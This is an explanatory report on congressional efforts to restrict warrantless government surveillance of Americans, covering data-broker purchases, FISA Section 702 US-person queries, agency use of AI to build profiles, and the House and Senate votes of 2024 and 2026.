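# Proposals in Congress to limit AI-enabled surveillance of Americans, and how legislators have divided

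## How agencies obtain and search Americans' data without a warrant

Federal agencies generally don't need a warrant to buy Americans' phone-location records from private sellers or to read messages that Americans exchanged with foreigners under surveillance. Since 2021, members of Congress have tried to restrict both practices, and since March 2026 some have also tried to limit the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor people in the United States. Congress has not enacted a ban on the purchases or a warrant requirement for the searches. The statute behind the searches, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues under a court approval that runs to March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters of Section 702 want to revive it through the annual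 defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, before a new Democratic majority takes over. As of mid-November, it was still unsettled whether the bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### The Fourth Amendment and records that someone else holds

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a home or a phone, the police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues if they show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For decades the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover information a person gives to someone else, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court let investigators obtain a suspect's bank records without a warrant, reasoning that he had taken the risk that his banks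 would pass on what he revealed to them. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

Applied strictly, the third-party doctrine would leave smartphone owners little privacy, since their phones report their location to a carrier, and often to several apps, all day. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records, because a long location history reveals a person's family, political, religious and sexual life. The ruling, which the majority called narrow, left the doctrine in place for bank records and dialed numbers and did not address collection for national security.

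Carpenter's phone company gave up its records under compulsion. Agencies that buy data regard a sale as a different matter. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service, told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for buying or using commercial data for intelligence purposes. Several arguments could support that position:

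- Some data on the market reveals nothing private, and some may fall outside *Carpenter*, so that the third-party doctrine still governs it.
- Courts sometimes excuse the government from the warrant rule when it has a "special need" beyond ordinary policing, and intelligence work may qualify.
- The seller may be able to consent on its own, much as one housemate can let the police into a shared apartment.

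The argument from consent looks weak for location data because, unlike housemates, who know that they share a home, people rarely know which companies are selling records of their movements.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data, usually fall outside that ban, so they can sell an agency the kind of location history that a phone company cannot. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed in April 2024, is meant to close this gap.

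### What the agencies' own advisers found

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, asked a panel of advisers how the 18 US intelligence agencies should handle "commercially available information", their term for data that anyone can buy, including foreign governments. She asked because the amount on the market kept growing, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023). The panel reported in January 2022, and the office released a declassified version in June 2023.

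The panel found that the agencies were buying a great deal of this data but could not say how much. An internal survey in early 2021 had failed to produce a complete answer, so the panel worked from samples. The FBI had a contract for social media alerts, and the Navy had one for a database on people and facilities tied to sanctioned groups. The DIA was paying another agency to buy phone-location data from around the world. It kept the American portion in a separate database, which its staff could search only with approval from lawyers, compliance officials and senior leaders, and they had received that approval five times in two and a half years.

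The DIA's record is fairly restrained, but that restraint came from its own procedures. The wider rules classed anything on public sale as "publicly available", like a newspaper or telephone directory. Staff also had to prefer the least intrusive means of collection, and buying data counted as unintrusive. In effect, the rules encouraged agencies to buy data, even when a purchased dataset covered millions of people and a targeted order would have covered one.

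The panel thought the data on sale could no longer be compared to a telephone directory, because it covered nearly everyone in detail that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason. Sellers often strip out names, but buyers can restore them. The panel cited a *New York Times* project in which reporters needed only minutes to start identifying people from 50 billion location points, collected from more than 12 million phones. The reporters also traced President Trump's movements through a member of his Secret Service detail. An agency could use the same kind of data to list everyone who attended a protest.

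The panel did not recommend requiring a warrant. Its instructions excluded legal analysis, and it considered the data valuable. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security, for instance, had used a commercial index of academic papers to find foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their home country's military. The panel asked the agencies to keep an inventory of the data they buy and to adopt common standards, with tighter guidance for sensitive material. It took no position on any bill but said that legislation could address its concerns.

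### How Section 702 works

Agencies obtain messages by a separate legal route. For ordinary FISA surveillance, the government must get an order for each target from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 606 targets of such orders in 2025, including 49 "US persons", a category that covers citizens, permanent residents and many American organizations. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the need for an individual order when the target is a foreigner abroad. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. Phone numbers and email addresses count as separate targets until analysts link them, so the number of people may be somewhat lower.

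The process starts each year when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA Court a certification describing the foreign intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collect. The court reviews whether these comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and its approval lasts up to a year. It has approved four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. In February 2025 the court rejected the first version of the drug certification because two agencies' search and handling rules did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans.

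Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI then choose the targets. Each target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States and from whom they expect foreign intelligence, but need not be a suspected spy or terrorist. Analysts write down their reasons, and Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterward, but no judge approves the individual targets.

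Next the government serves a directive on a company that carries or stores the target's communications, such as an email provider. The company must hand them over. It can contest the directive before the FISA Court, but it risks a fine of $250,000 a day if it refuses to comply, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Although Section 702 has lapsed, the 2008 law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire and still protects complying companies from lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

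When an American writes to a surveillance target, the agency receives the American's message too. Officials call this incidental collection because the American was not the target, though agencies know it will happen. Before Section 702 was renewed in 2024, Congress heard complaints about the lack of data on the extent of this collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

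The fight in Congress is mostly about the US-person query, a search of stored Section 702 material using an American's name, phone number, email address or other identifier. The person running the query must have a specific factual basis to expect that it will return foreign intelligence. At the FBI, a supervisor or lawyer must usually approve it first. A judge is generally not involved. The FBI receives material from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets. The meaning of "query" is also in dispute, because an FBI tool let staff filter a target's messages by participant without logging a search. The FISA Court has reportedly ruled that such filtering counts as a query when staff use it to look for Americans, and the administration planned to appeal, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit*.

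Defenders of the current system point out that a query collects nothing new and only sorts material the government already holds lawfully. It can also clear an innocent person who shares a suspect's name. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania compares calling a query "warrantless" to calling a microwave oven "unlicensed," which is accurate, but no law requires the license. Critics respond that the government would have to show a court probable cause to target an American directly, yet it can read part of the same correspondence without doing so by searching for her name in messages it collected from foreigners. The two sides disagree about whether the search is a separate intrusion on her privacy or just a later use of a lawful collection.

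### One case in three steps

A hypothetical case shows where each kind of restriction would apply. Anna Reed, a consultant in Chicago, regularly emails a client in Istanbul who is a Section 702 target.

1. An agency acquires her data. From a broker it buys a year of location records for phones in Chicago, and hers is among them under an advertising number. Her emails arrive separately, through the directive to her client's email provider. A purchase ban would keep the location records out of the agency's hands. It would not affect the emails.
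2. An analyst searches for her. He enters her name and email address in the Section 702 database and reads what comes back. In the location file he finds the phone that spends its nights at her address. A warrant requirement would send him to a court before he ran the database search or before he opened the results, depending on the bill. It would not cover his search of the location file, which did not come from Section 702.
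3. The agency turns to an AI system. The system joins the location file and the emails to travel, property and social media records, then looks for everyone in Chicago whose movements or contacts resemble Reed's. It produces profiles of several thousand people, and no analyst had typed in any of their names. A limit on AI use would apply at this point, even if the agency had acquired every record lawfully.

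George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that data-broker purchases have "nothing to do with this authority", meaning Section 702. He is right about the law, and that is a reason to handle the two in separate bills. The legal distinction matters less for Reed, because the agency can combine her emails and movements in one profile.

It is also unclear how far a warrant requirement would cover AI analysis. FISA defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications, which describes an analyst typing a name better than software scanning a whole collection for a pattern. The FISA Court's reported ruling on the FBI's filter suggests that judges may read the definition broadly, but a person still selected a participant when using that tool.

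### What AI changes

For most of American history, close surveillance was too expensive to be common. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical ones. Following one suspect for a month took a team of officers, so the police rarely did it. Phone-location data removed most of the cost of following people, but interpreting the results remained expensive because someone still had to match phones to names, read the messages and notice what connected them.

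AI reduces the remaining work of analyzing data the agencies already have. In a statement on commercial data, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that records that seem harmless individually "can in the aggregate raise significant privacy and civil liberty concerns" once agencies have enough of them and "increasingly sophisticated analytic tools". A year of a person's stops, combined with their purchases and contacts, can reveal an illness or religion that a single stop at a clinic would not. Software can draw that inference for a whole city about as easily as for one resident.

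Haines's advisers warned that agencies may reuse data for purposes they did not have in mind when they bought it, so a privacy review from the time of purchase may no longer reflect the risk. A location file that an agency could barely search when it arrived may yield detailed profiles a few years later, with no new purchase for anyone to review. The ability to extract more from the data also makes it useful to the agencies. The advisers described NSA analysts who combined commercial data with intercepted signals and found 49 more internet addresses tied to a hacking operation.

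The older proposals in Congress don't mention AI. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, first introduced in 2021, covers what data agencies may buy, and the warrant amendment that the House voted on in April 2024 covers what they may look up. Both would limit AI only by limiting the data it can use. An AI system cannot profile someone from a location file that the agency was unable to buy, but neither measure would limit what the system does with records the agency holds lawfully, including the government's own travel and tax files. Only later bills, such as Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of March 2026, regulate the analysis itself.

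## April 2024: the House backs a ban on data purchases and Congress renews Section 702

The House voted on the two older proposals in April 2024. On April 12, a proposal to require a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' messages failed in a 212–212 tie. On April 17, the House passed a ban on data purchases, 219–199. The Senate then rejected a narrower warrant rule, did not take up the purchase ban, and renewed Section 702 for two years.

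### How the purchase ban reached a vote

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in the Senate in April 2021. Wyden wanted data brokers to face the same rules as phone and email companies, while Paul said he wanted to stop the government "buying its way around the Bill of Rights" (Office of Senator Steve Daines, *Daines Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop the Sale of Montanans' Personal Information*). The bill began with three Republican sponsors and 17 Democratic ones, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer (The Washington Times, 2021). Its endorsers ranged from the NAACP to the conservative group FreedomWorks. Two advertising trade groups also backed it, perhaps because it restricted the government's purchases of data but not their own use of it.

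That version died in committee. In July 2023 Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 4639, with three other Republicans and four Democrats. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 30–0 five days later, but the full House did not vote on it for another nine months, according to LegiScan's *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*. It reached the floor only because Speaker Mike Johnson offered a separate vote to Republicans who wanted it attached to the Section 702 renewal and had blocked that renewal.

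Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that the House was about to stop the CIA from buying data even though his committee had not held a hearing. He also thought Congress should probably regulate the purchases more than it did. The bill had been before the committee since July 2023, though the Republican chair, Mike Turner of Ohio, controlled the agenda.

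### What the ban would cover

The *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, as the House passed it, would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from paying a third party for location information, the contents of communications, or the customer records that phone and internet companies keep. It would protect everyone in the United States, and Americans abroad. The ban would apply when a broker got the data from a phone or internet company, an online account or a device, no matter how many times the data had been passed on since.

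The bill's ban would cover a dataset with names removed if someone could restore them using other information. That includes the location file in which Anna Reed, the consultant in the earlier example, appeared only under an advertising number. Agencies also couldn't pay for records that someone had hacked, obtained by deceit or taken in breach of a provider's privacy policy.

The ban would cover state and local police as well as federal agencies. An agency outside law enforcement and intelligence could still buy the data but couldn't share it with agencies barred from buying it. Courts and government bodies couldn't accept as evidence any records acquired in violation of the ban or anything derived from them.

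Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, added four exceptions on the House floor to answer police concerns:

- posts that people have made public on social media;
- public government records and material in widely distributed media;
- records for a background check, if the person consents in writing and the agency later destroys them;
- data from automated license plate readers.

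These exceptions exclude much of the data used in AI surveillance from the ban. In 2021, Sean Vitka of the advocacy group Demand Progress cited Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that copies photos from the internet, as an example of the brokers that made the bill urgent. Under the 2024 text, agencies could probably have kept paying for searches of publicly posted photos. Jerry Nadler of New York, the bill's lead Democrat in the House, called the use of public photos for facial recognition a problem, but one to address another day, according to the Congressional Record (2024).

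An agency that could no longer buy a record would have to demand it through legal process. The standard would vary by type of record, although news reports described it as a warrant requirement. A court would apply the strictest rule for requesting the same record from a phone or internet company. Under *Carpenter*, an agency would need a warrant for a long location history. For some other customer records, it would need a court order that requires less than probable cause, and for basic details such as a name and address, only a subpoena. For foreign intelligence, the bill would let agencies get the location, browsing and search histories of people in the United States only through FISA. Agencies generally direct these orders at particular people or accounts, so the orders would be a poor substitute for buying a whole city's location data.

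### The dispute over the ban

The White House opposed the bill the day before the vote. In *Statement of Administration Policy*, President Biden (2024) objected that foreign governments and private companies could keep buying the same data. He argued that Americans would gain no privacy, while U.S. agencies would lose information they used against hackers, terrorists and fentanyl traffickers.

Davidson replied that the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not commerce, and that the House had voted the month before to ban sales of Americans' data to foreign adversaries. Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican who worried that agencies would buy lists of gun owners, added that companies can't put anyone in jail. These replies answer the claim that the ban would bring no privacy benefit, since limiting what the government knows has some value even if advertisers know it too, but they don't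 show that agencies could do without the data.

In The Hill's *House passes bill requiring warrant to purchase data from third parties*, administration officials said that an agency often can't tell whether a person was in the United States when a piece of data was created, and that finding out may require intruding further on that person's privacy. An agency may not know what a dataset contains until it has it. The Defense Intelligence Agency stores American location records separately, which suggests that agencies can sort such data, but only after buying it. The bill made no exception for an agency that buys a foreign dataset and then removes Americans' records.

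Police groups and House members who had been officers argued that investigators need commercial data quickly, and often before they have probable cause. John Rutherford, a Florida Republican and former sheriff, said his officers had saved lives in cases where minutes mattered. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, thought the lack of probable cause was a reason to support the bill, because the Fourth Amendment exists to stop searches that the government can't yet justify. Her answer didn't address emergencies, for which the purchase ban had no exception. A broker could probably still have volunteered records in an emergency, since the ban covered only data that an agency got in exchange for something of value.

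Turner told the House that the bill had "no exception, zero". The Higgins amendment, which the House adopted later that day, made this untrue, but Turner was right about his main example, that police could not have paid for stolen data to investigate identity theft or a ransomware attack.

Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, proposed to exempt any information that an agency "could lawfully access without a warrant". He argued that the bill went beyond the Fourth Amendment protections described in its title. His argument had some merit, because the ban covers some records that police can already demand with a subpoena.

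But his amendment would have undone most of the ban. The Defense Intelligence Agency could have kept buying location data, since it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant. Agencies could also have bought records that otherwise require a court order short of a warrant. Nadler added that nobody knew how a broker would sell a subscription limited to information that doesn't require a warrant. The House rejected the amendment 176–246, with 101 Democrats and 75 Republicans in favor.

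The bill then passed, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favor and 90 Republicans and 109 Democrats opposed, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 17, 2024* (2024). The Congressional Record lists Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, as voting for the bill, and their deputies, Steve Scalise and Katherine Clark, as voting against it.

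Wyden urged the Senate to follow quickly. The National Security Council wouldn't say whether Biden would veto the bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes bill barring spy agencies, law enforcement from buying Americans' personal data*. The Senate received H.R. 4639 on April 18 and took no further action, so the bill never reached Biden. Schumer, who had sponsored the 2021 version, was still majority leader and controlled the schedule. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, so a new version would have to start again in committee.

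### How Congress renewed Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on April 19, 2024. Johnson first tried to bring up the renewal bill, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), on April 10, but the House rejected the rule, the resolution that sets the terms of debate, by 193–228. The minority party normally opposes the majority's rules, so a few Republican defections could defeat one. Bloomberg Government's *Hardliners Tank Spy Powers Bill as Trouble Brews for Johnson* (2024) reports that 19 Republicans voted no. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had come out against the bill that day.

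Johnson shortened the renewal from five years to two and promised the vote on Davidson's bill. A new rule passed on April 12 with only Republican votes.

The main contest was over an amendment from Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, and Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat. It would have prohibited warrantless searches for Americans' communications in Section 702 data. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series II* (2024), it made exceptions for imminent threats of death or bodily harm, for searches with the person's consent, and for known cybersecurity threat signatures, which are technical traces of an attack. The amendment failed on a 212–212 tie, with Republicans supporting it 128–86 and Democrats opposing it 84–126. Johnson, who as Speaker didn't have to vote, voted no.

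The House then passed RISAA 273–147, with majorities of both parties. In the Senate, opponents used the approaching deadline to obtain votes on six amendments. The Senate defeated all of them:

- Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and a North Dakota Republican, Kevin Cramer, proposed a narrower warrant rule. Analysts could have searched for an American's name freely but would have needed a court's approval to read the messages they found. It failed 42–50.
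- Wyden proposed to remove a new, wider definition of the companies that must help with surveillance. His amendment failed 34–58, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 1820 to House Bill 7888* (2024).
- Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, wanted a larger role for the outside lawyers who advise the FISA Court.
- Paul, who thought that the government should not use FISA against Americans at all, offered two amendments, and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, offered one.

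The Senate passed the bill 60–34 just after the midnight deadline, according to ProPublica's *H.R.7888* (2024). It needed 60 votes. Biden signed it on April 20.

### What RISAA changed

Supporters and critics of the new law disagreed largely about whether rules that an agency applies to itself count as reform. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2024) called the law's safeguards the "most robust set of reforms ever included" in a Section 702 renewal. Techdirt's *Senate Approves Section 702 Reauthorization, Keeps Only The Bad Stuff* (2024) said it contained almost no reform.

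RISAA put the FBI's internal approval step for US-person queries into law. It also forbids queries meant solely to find evidence of a crime, with some exceptions. An amendment from Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, requires the FBI to report the number of its queries to Congress every quarter and lets senior members of Congress attend FISA Court proceedings. None of these measures requires an analyst to get a judge's approval before reading an American's messages.

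Other parts of the law expanded surveillance. One amendment added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, which prepared the way for the drug certification that the FISA Court approved in 2025. Another allowed agencies to use Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States.

The most disputed expansion was to the definition of companies that must assist with surveillance. The old definition covered phone companies, email and cloud services, and other communications providers with access to people's messages. RISAA added any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, but exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The change followed a FISA Court ruling that a company, reportedly a data center operator, fell outside the old definition.

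Turner's amendment with the new wording passed the House 236–186. Supporters presented it as a fix for that one gap. Wyden argued that the wording could cover almost anyone who installs or repairs a router or server, and the text supports him, since access to the equipment is enough. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, conceded that the wording could be better and promised to work on narrowing it later. The definition gives the government more places to collect from, and so more chances to pick up Americans' messages incidentally, though it doesn't change who may be a target.

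### The argument over a warrant for searches

Supporters of a warrant relied heavily on the FBI's record. A FISA Court opinion released in May 2023 described improper searches for people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. These cases gave members of both parties reason to distrust the FBI, and Techdirt attributes much of the Republican support for limits to misuse that had affected Republicans. The FBI had since tightened its rules, and the number of searches had fallen sharply. Supporters saw this as evidence that oversight works, but also that Americans' privacy depended on rules that later FBI leaders could relax.

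Supporters also argued from the separation of powers. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that when the executive branch wants someone's information, it must go to a separate branch and show probable cause. He made this argument for the warrant amendment and, a few days later, for the purchase ban. Durbin supported a warrant requirement but said he had never questioned the value of Section 702.

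In reply, the Office of Management and Budget warned that the Biggs amendment would "rebuild a wall" around information the government already held lawfully. The phrase recalls the barriers that kept intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information before the September 11, 2001, attacks. According to the Congressional Record, one opponent went further in the House debate and claimed that the amendment would give constitutional rights to America's adversaries. That was an exaggeration, because the amendment restricted searches for Americans and would still have let analysts search for a foreign target and read his messages without a warrant.

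Opponents also feared delay. The emergency exception covered imminent threats of death or bodily harm, which would include many terrorist plots. It would not obviously cover a foreign spy recruiting an engineer or an ongoing theft of military technology. Supporters could have widened the exception, but each addition would have left more searches to the agencies' judgment.

Probable cause is a harder problem, and a faster court wouldn't solve it. Turner, Himes and Warner all stressed that agencies use these searches early in an inquiry, to find out whether an American's contact with a foreign target means anything. If the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service has discussed an American scientist, she may be an agent, a possible recruit or a victim. If she is a victim, the FBI will never have probable cause against her, so no judge could approve the search. The FBI could ask for her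 consent, but that would reveal its interest before it knew which she was.

Jacobs's answer on data purchases, that the government shouldn't get to look if it can't show probable cause, applies here too. That position is consistent, but it accepts that agencies will miss some things. The Durbin amendment tried to reduce this drawback by letting an analyst check whether a name appeared in the data before going to court. Most searches return nothing, so the government would have needed far fewer warrants. In the scientist's case, though, the FBI would have known that messages about her existed without being able to read them.

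Himes accepted that Section 702 needed substantial reform but thought RISAA provided it. In *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Himes 2024), he described the program as the country's most important intelligence authority and arguably its most heavily overseen. He and Durbin, who also valued the program, disagreed mainly about whether internal approval and later review could replace a judge.

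### Who voted for both restrictions

The party totals come from the House Republican Cloakroom's records for April 17 and its *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 12, 2024* (2024).

| House vote | Result | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant amendment, April 12 | 212–212 | 128–86 | 84–126 |
| Wider definition of companies, April 12 | 236–186 | 110–104 | 126–82 |
| Renewal of Section 702, April 12 | 273–147 | 126–88 | 147–59 |
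| LaLota amendment, April 17 | 176–246 | 75–139 | 101–107 |
| Purchase ban, April 17 | 219–199 | 123–90 | 96–109 |

Support for both restrictions came from the right of the Republican Party and the left of the Democratic Party. Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024) lists Biggs, Jayapal, Jordan, Nadler, Davidson and Zoe Lofgren of California as the warrant amendment's six sponsors. All six also voted for the purchase ban. Turner and Himes opposed both.

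Republican support hardly changed between the two votes, so the purchase ban passed mainly because more Democrats voted for it. At least 12 Democrats who voted for the ban had not voted for the warrant amendment. The reason isn't clear from the totals, but the ban was easier to support in one respect, because it didn't affect a program that was about to expire and that the White House called essential.

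Johnson also backed only the purchase ban. He had supported tighter limits on Section 702 as a member of the Judiciary Committee but said classified briefings he received as Speaker had changed his mind. Elissa Slotkin, then a House Democrat from Michigan and later the sponsor of the AI Guardrails Act, voted against the purchase ban.

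## 2026: Section 702 lapses over warrants and the choice of intelligence chief

The two-year renewal of Section 702 that Congress passed in 2024 ran out in April 2026. The Trump administration wanted another renewal with no changes, while members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement first. Congress kept Section 702 in force through the spring with two short extensions. A third extension failed in June, after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

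### The administration's request and three rival bills

The administration asked for an 18-month extension without amendments, arguing that military operations especially needed the program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). On the Senate floor, Durbin called this a "no-strings-attached" extension and said the White House adviser Stephen Miller was leading the effort (Congressional Record). The government also says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, his morning intelligence summary, relies on Section 702. Trump had opposed the 2024 renewal, but *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (Silverio, 2026) reports that he called for this one on April 15.

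Supporters of a warrant had three bills to choose from, each of which would have renewed Section 702 with new limits.

| | SAFE Act | Government Surveillance Reform Act | Protect Liberty Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lee (R), Durbin (D) | Wyden (D), Lee (R), Davidson (R), Lofgren (D) | Biggs (R) |
| Court approval needed | Before reading an American's messages | Before reading messages or other information that police would need a warrant to get | Before running the search |
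| Whom it protects | Americans | Americans, and anyone in the United States | Americans |
| Data purchases | Banned, with an exception for some mixed datasets | Banned for federal agencies | Banned for federal agencies |

All three make exceptions for emergencies, for consent and for some cybersecurity work. In the two broader bills, an emergency means an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm, as it did in the amendment that failed on a tie in 2024. For cybersecurity, the Protect Liberty Act would let analysts search only for the known technical signature of an attack, and they couldn't open any further messages. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would let them read messages for any defensive purpose, as long as they explained themselves to the FISA Court and Congress within 14 days.

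The SAFE Act is the closest to what the administration wanted. It would renew Section 702 for two years and, like Durbin's 2024 amendment, require court approval only for reading the messages that a search found. It also tries to address the Biden administration's objection to the 2024 purchase ban, that an agency often can't tell whose records a dataset contains before buying it. According to *Lee, Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Protections Against Warrantless Data Searches* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, agencies could buy a dataset if they couldn't identify and exclude Americans' records beforehand, but would have to follow strict limits on keeping and using those records. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists Cramer, Durbin's Republican partner in 2024, as a cosponsor.

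The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would renew the program for four years and is much broader. Its purchase rules for federal law enforcement would close a gap in the 2024 bill, which exempted photos that people had posted publicly. The new bill also exempts public data, but not location or biometric information, so it would probably stop the FBI from buying face data taken from the web. It would restrict searches of purchased data too. An FBI analyst could look up a person in a location file only with that person's consent, in response to a threat to their safety, or with a court order strong enough to compel a company to hand over their records. The 2024 bill also covered state and local police, but the new one would only require them to report their purchases each year.

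*Congressman Biggs Introduces Bill to End Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), from Congressman Andy Biggs's office, lists three cosponsors of the Protect Liberty Act, all Republicans: Eli Crane of Arizona, Higgins and Clyde. The bill had broader support outside Congress, with endorsements from the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for limited government. The Government Surveillance Reform Act had cosponsors from both the left and the right. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, names Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, along with Jacobs and Jayapal in the House.

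Wyden and Lofgren both cited advances in AI as a reason for their bill, and two of the bills deal with automated searches. The Protect Liberty Act defines a query as "any technique, whether manual or automated", for detecting or retrieving Section 702 information. It would cover a scan meant even partly to find information about Americans. It would also cover a scan of a mixed database that includes Section 702 material, unless the agency can keep that material out of the search. The system in Reed's case, which looked for everyone in Chicago who resembled her, would meet this definition. No court could find probable cause against thousands of people whom nobody had yet named, so in practice the rule would ban such scans of Section 702 data outside the exceptions.

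The Government Surveillance Reform Act also covers automated searches, but it keeps the older idea that a query uses "terms", so it might not cover software that looks for a pattern without a search term. The bill is clearer about the FBI's filtering tool, since it counts retrieval from a subset of the data as a query.

### Lee's position

Mike Lee of Utah sponsored both Senate bills, which suggests he would accept either a narrow or a broad warrant rule, but not a bill without one. He has said that Congress should get warrant requirements and penalties for privacy violations "in exchange for reauthorizing Section 702" (Senator Mike Lee's office, *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*). Because the program expires every few years, he can bargain over its renewal, and he was willing to let it lapse if he got nothing in return.

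Lee bases his case on past misuse, citing searches aimed at journalists, political commentators and campaign donors, and the monitoring of sitting members of Congress. Unlike Paul, who in 2024 wanted to stop the government from using FISA against Americans at all, Lee would keep the program. He and Durbin made the argument together in *The New York Times* on April 17, describing themselves as senators who disagree on many issues.

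### Two readings of the FBI's search counts

Both sides used the FBI's own figures for US-person queries. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives these totals:

| Year | US-person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The fact sheet presents them as a 94 percent drop since 2022. Defenders of the program say the drop shows that the FBI's reforms worked, and ODNI attributes much of the lower 2024 count to changes in RISAA, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. But RISAA can't explain the whole drop, because the count had already fallen by more than half in 2023, before Congress passed the law, when the FBI was tightening its own rules.

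The same figures show a rise of about a third from 2024, which ODNI called slight. The FBI reported the new total to Congress in a March 11 letter, during the renewal debate. The letter gave no reason for the increase, according to The Record. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute that supports a warrant, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number could be much higher. That objection is more serious than the one-year rise, which is small compared with the earlier fall, because an incomplete count can't establish how far searches have fallen.

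The lower count also weakens the argument that a warrant requirement would overburden the courts. At 7,413 searches a year, the FBI runs about 20 a day, and most return nothing, so it would have to go to court for few of them under a rule like the SAFE Act's. If the FBI has been undercounting, however, both the courts' workload and the intrusion on privacy would be larger.

### April: two short extensions and a digital dollar

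After disputes among House Republicans blocked longer extensions, Congress passed a 10-day extension in April that kept Section 702 in force until the end of the month. Biggs tried to add his warrant rule to the renewal bill, H.R. 8035. He submitted the Protect Liberty Act to the House Rules Committee as a replacement for the bill, and then submitted a shorter amendment that added a warrant requirement.

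On April 29, the House voted 235–191 for a bill that would have renewed Section 702 for three years without a warrant requirement. The bill included criminal penalties for improper queries, approval by lawyers, and new reviews of the FBI's searches, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who had succeeded Turner as chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called these measurable improvements. Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute objected that all the oversight would remain inside the executive branch. That was slightly overstated, because the bill would also have given members of Congress more access to the FISA Court, but no judge would have approved the searches.

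Himes complained that Republicans hadn't used the process to debate bipartisan reforms. He said he couldn't in good conscience let the program expire, and recalled the 161 Connecticut residents killed on September 11, 2001.

The bill failed in the Senate over a different privacy issue. House conservatives had attached a ban on a digital dollar issued by the Federal Reserve because they feared the currency would let the government watch people's purchases. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, refused to pass the ban together with the renewal of Section 702, and the Senate rejected the House bill on April 30.

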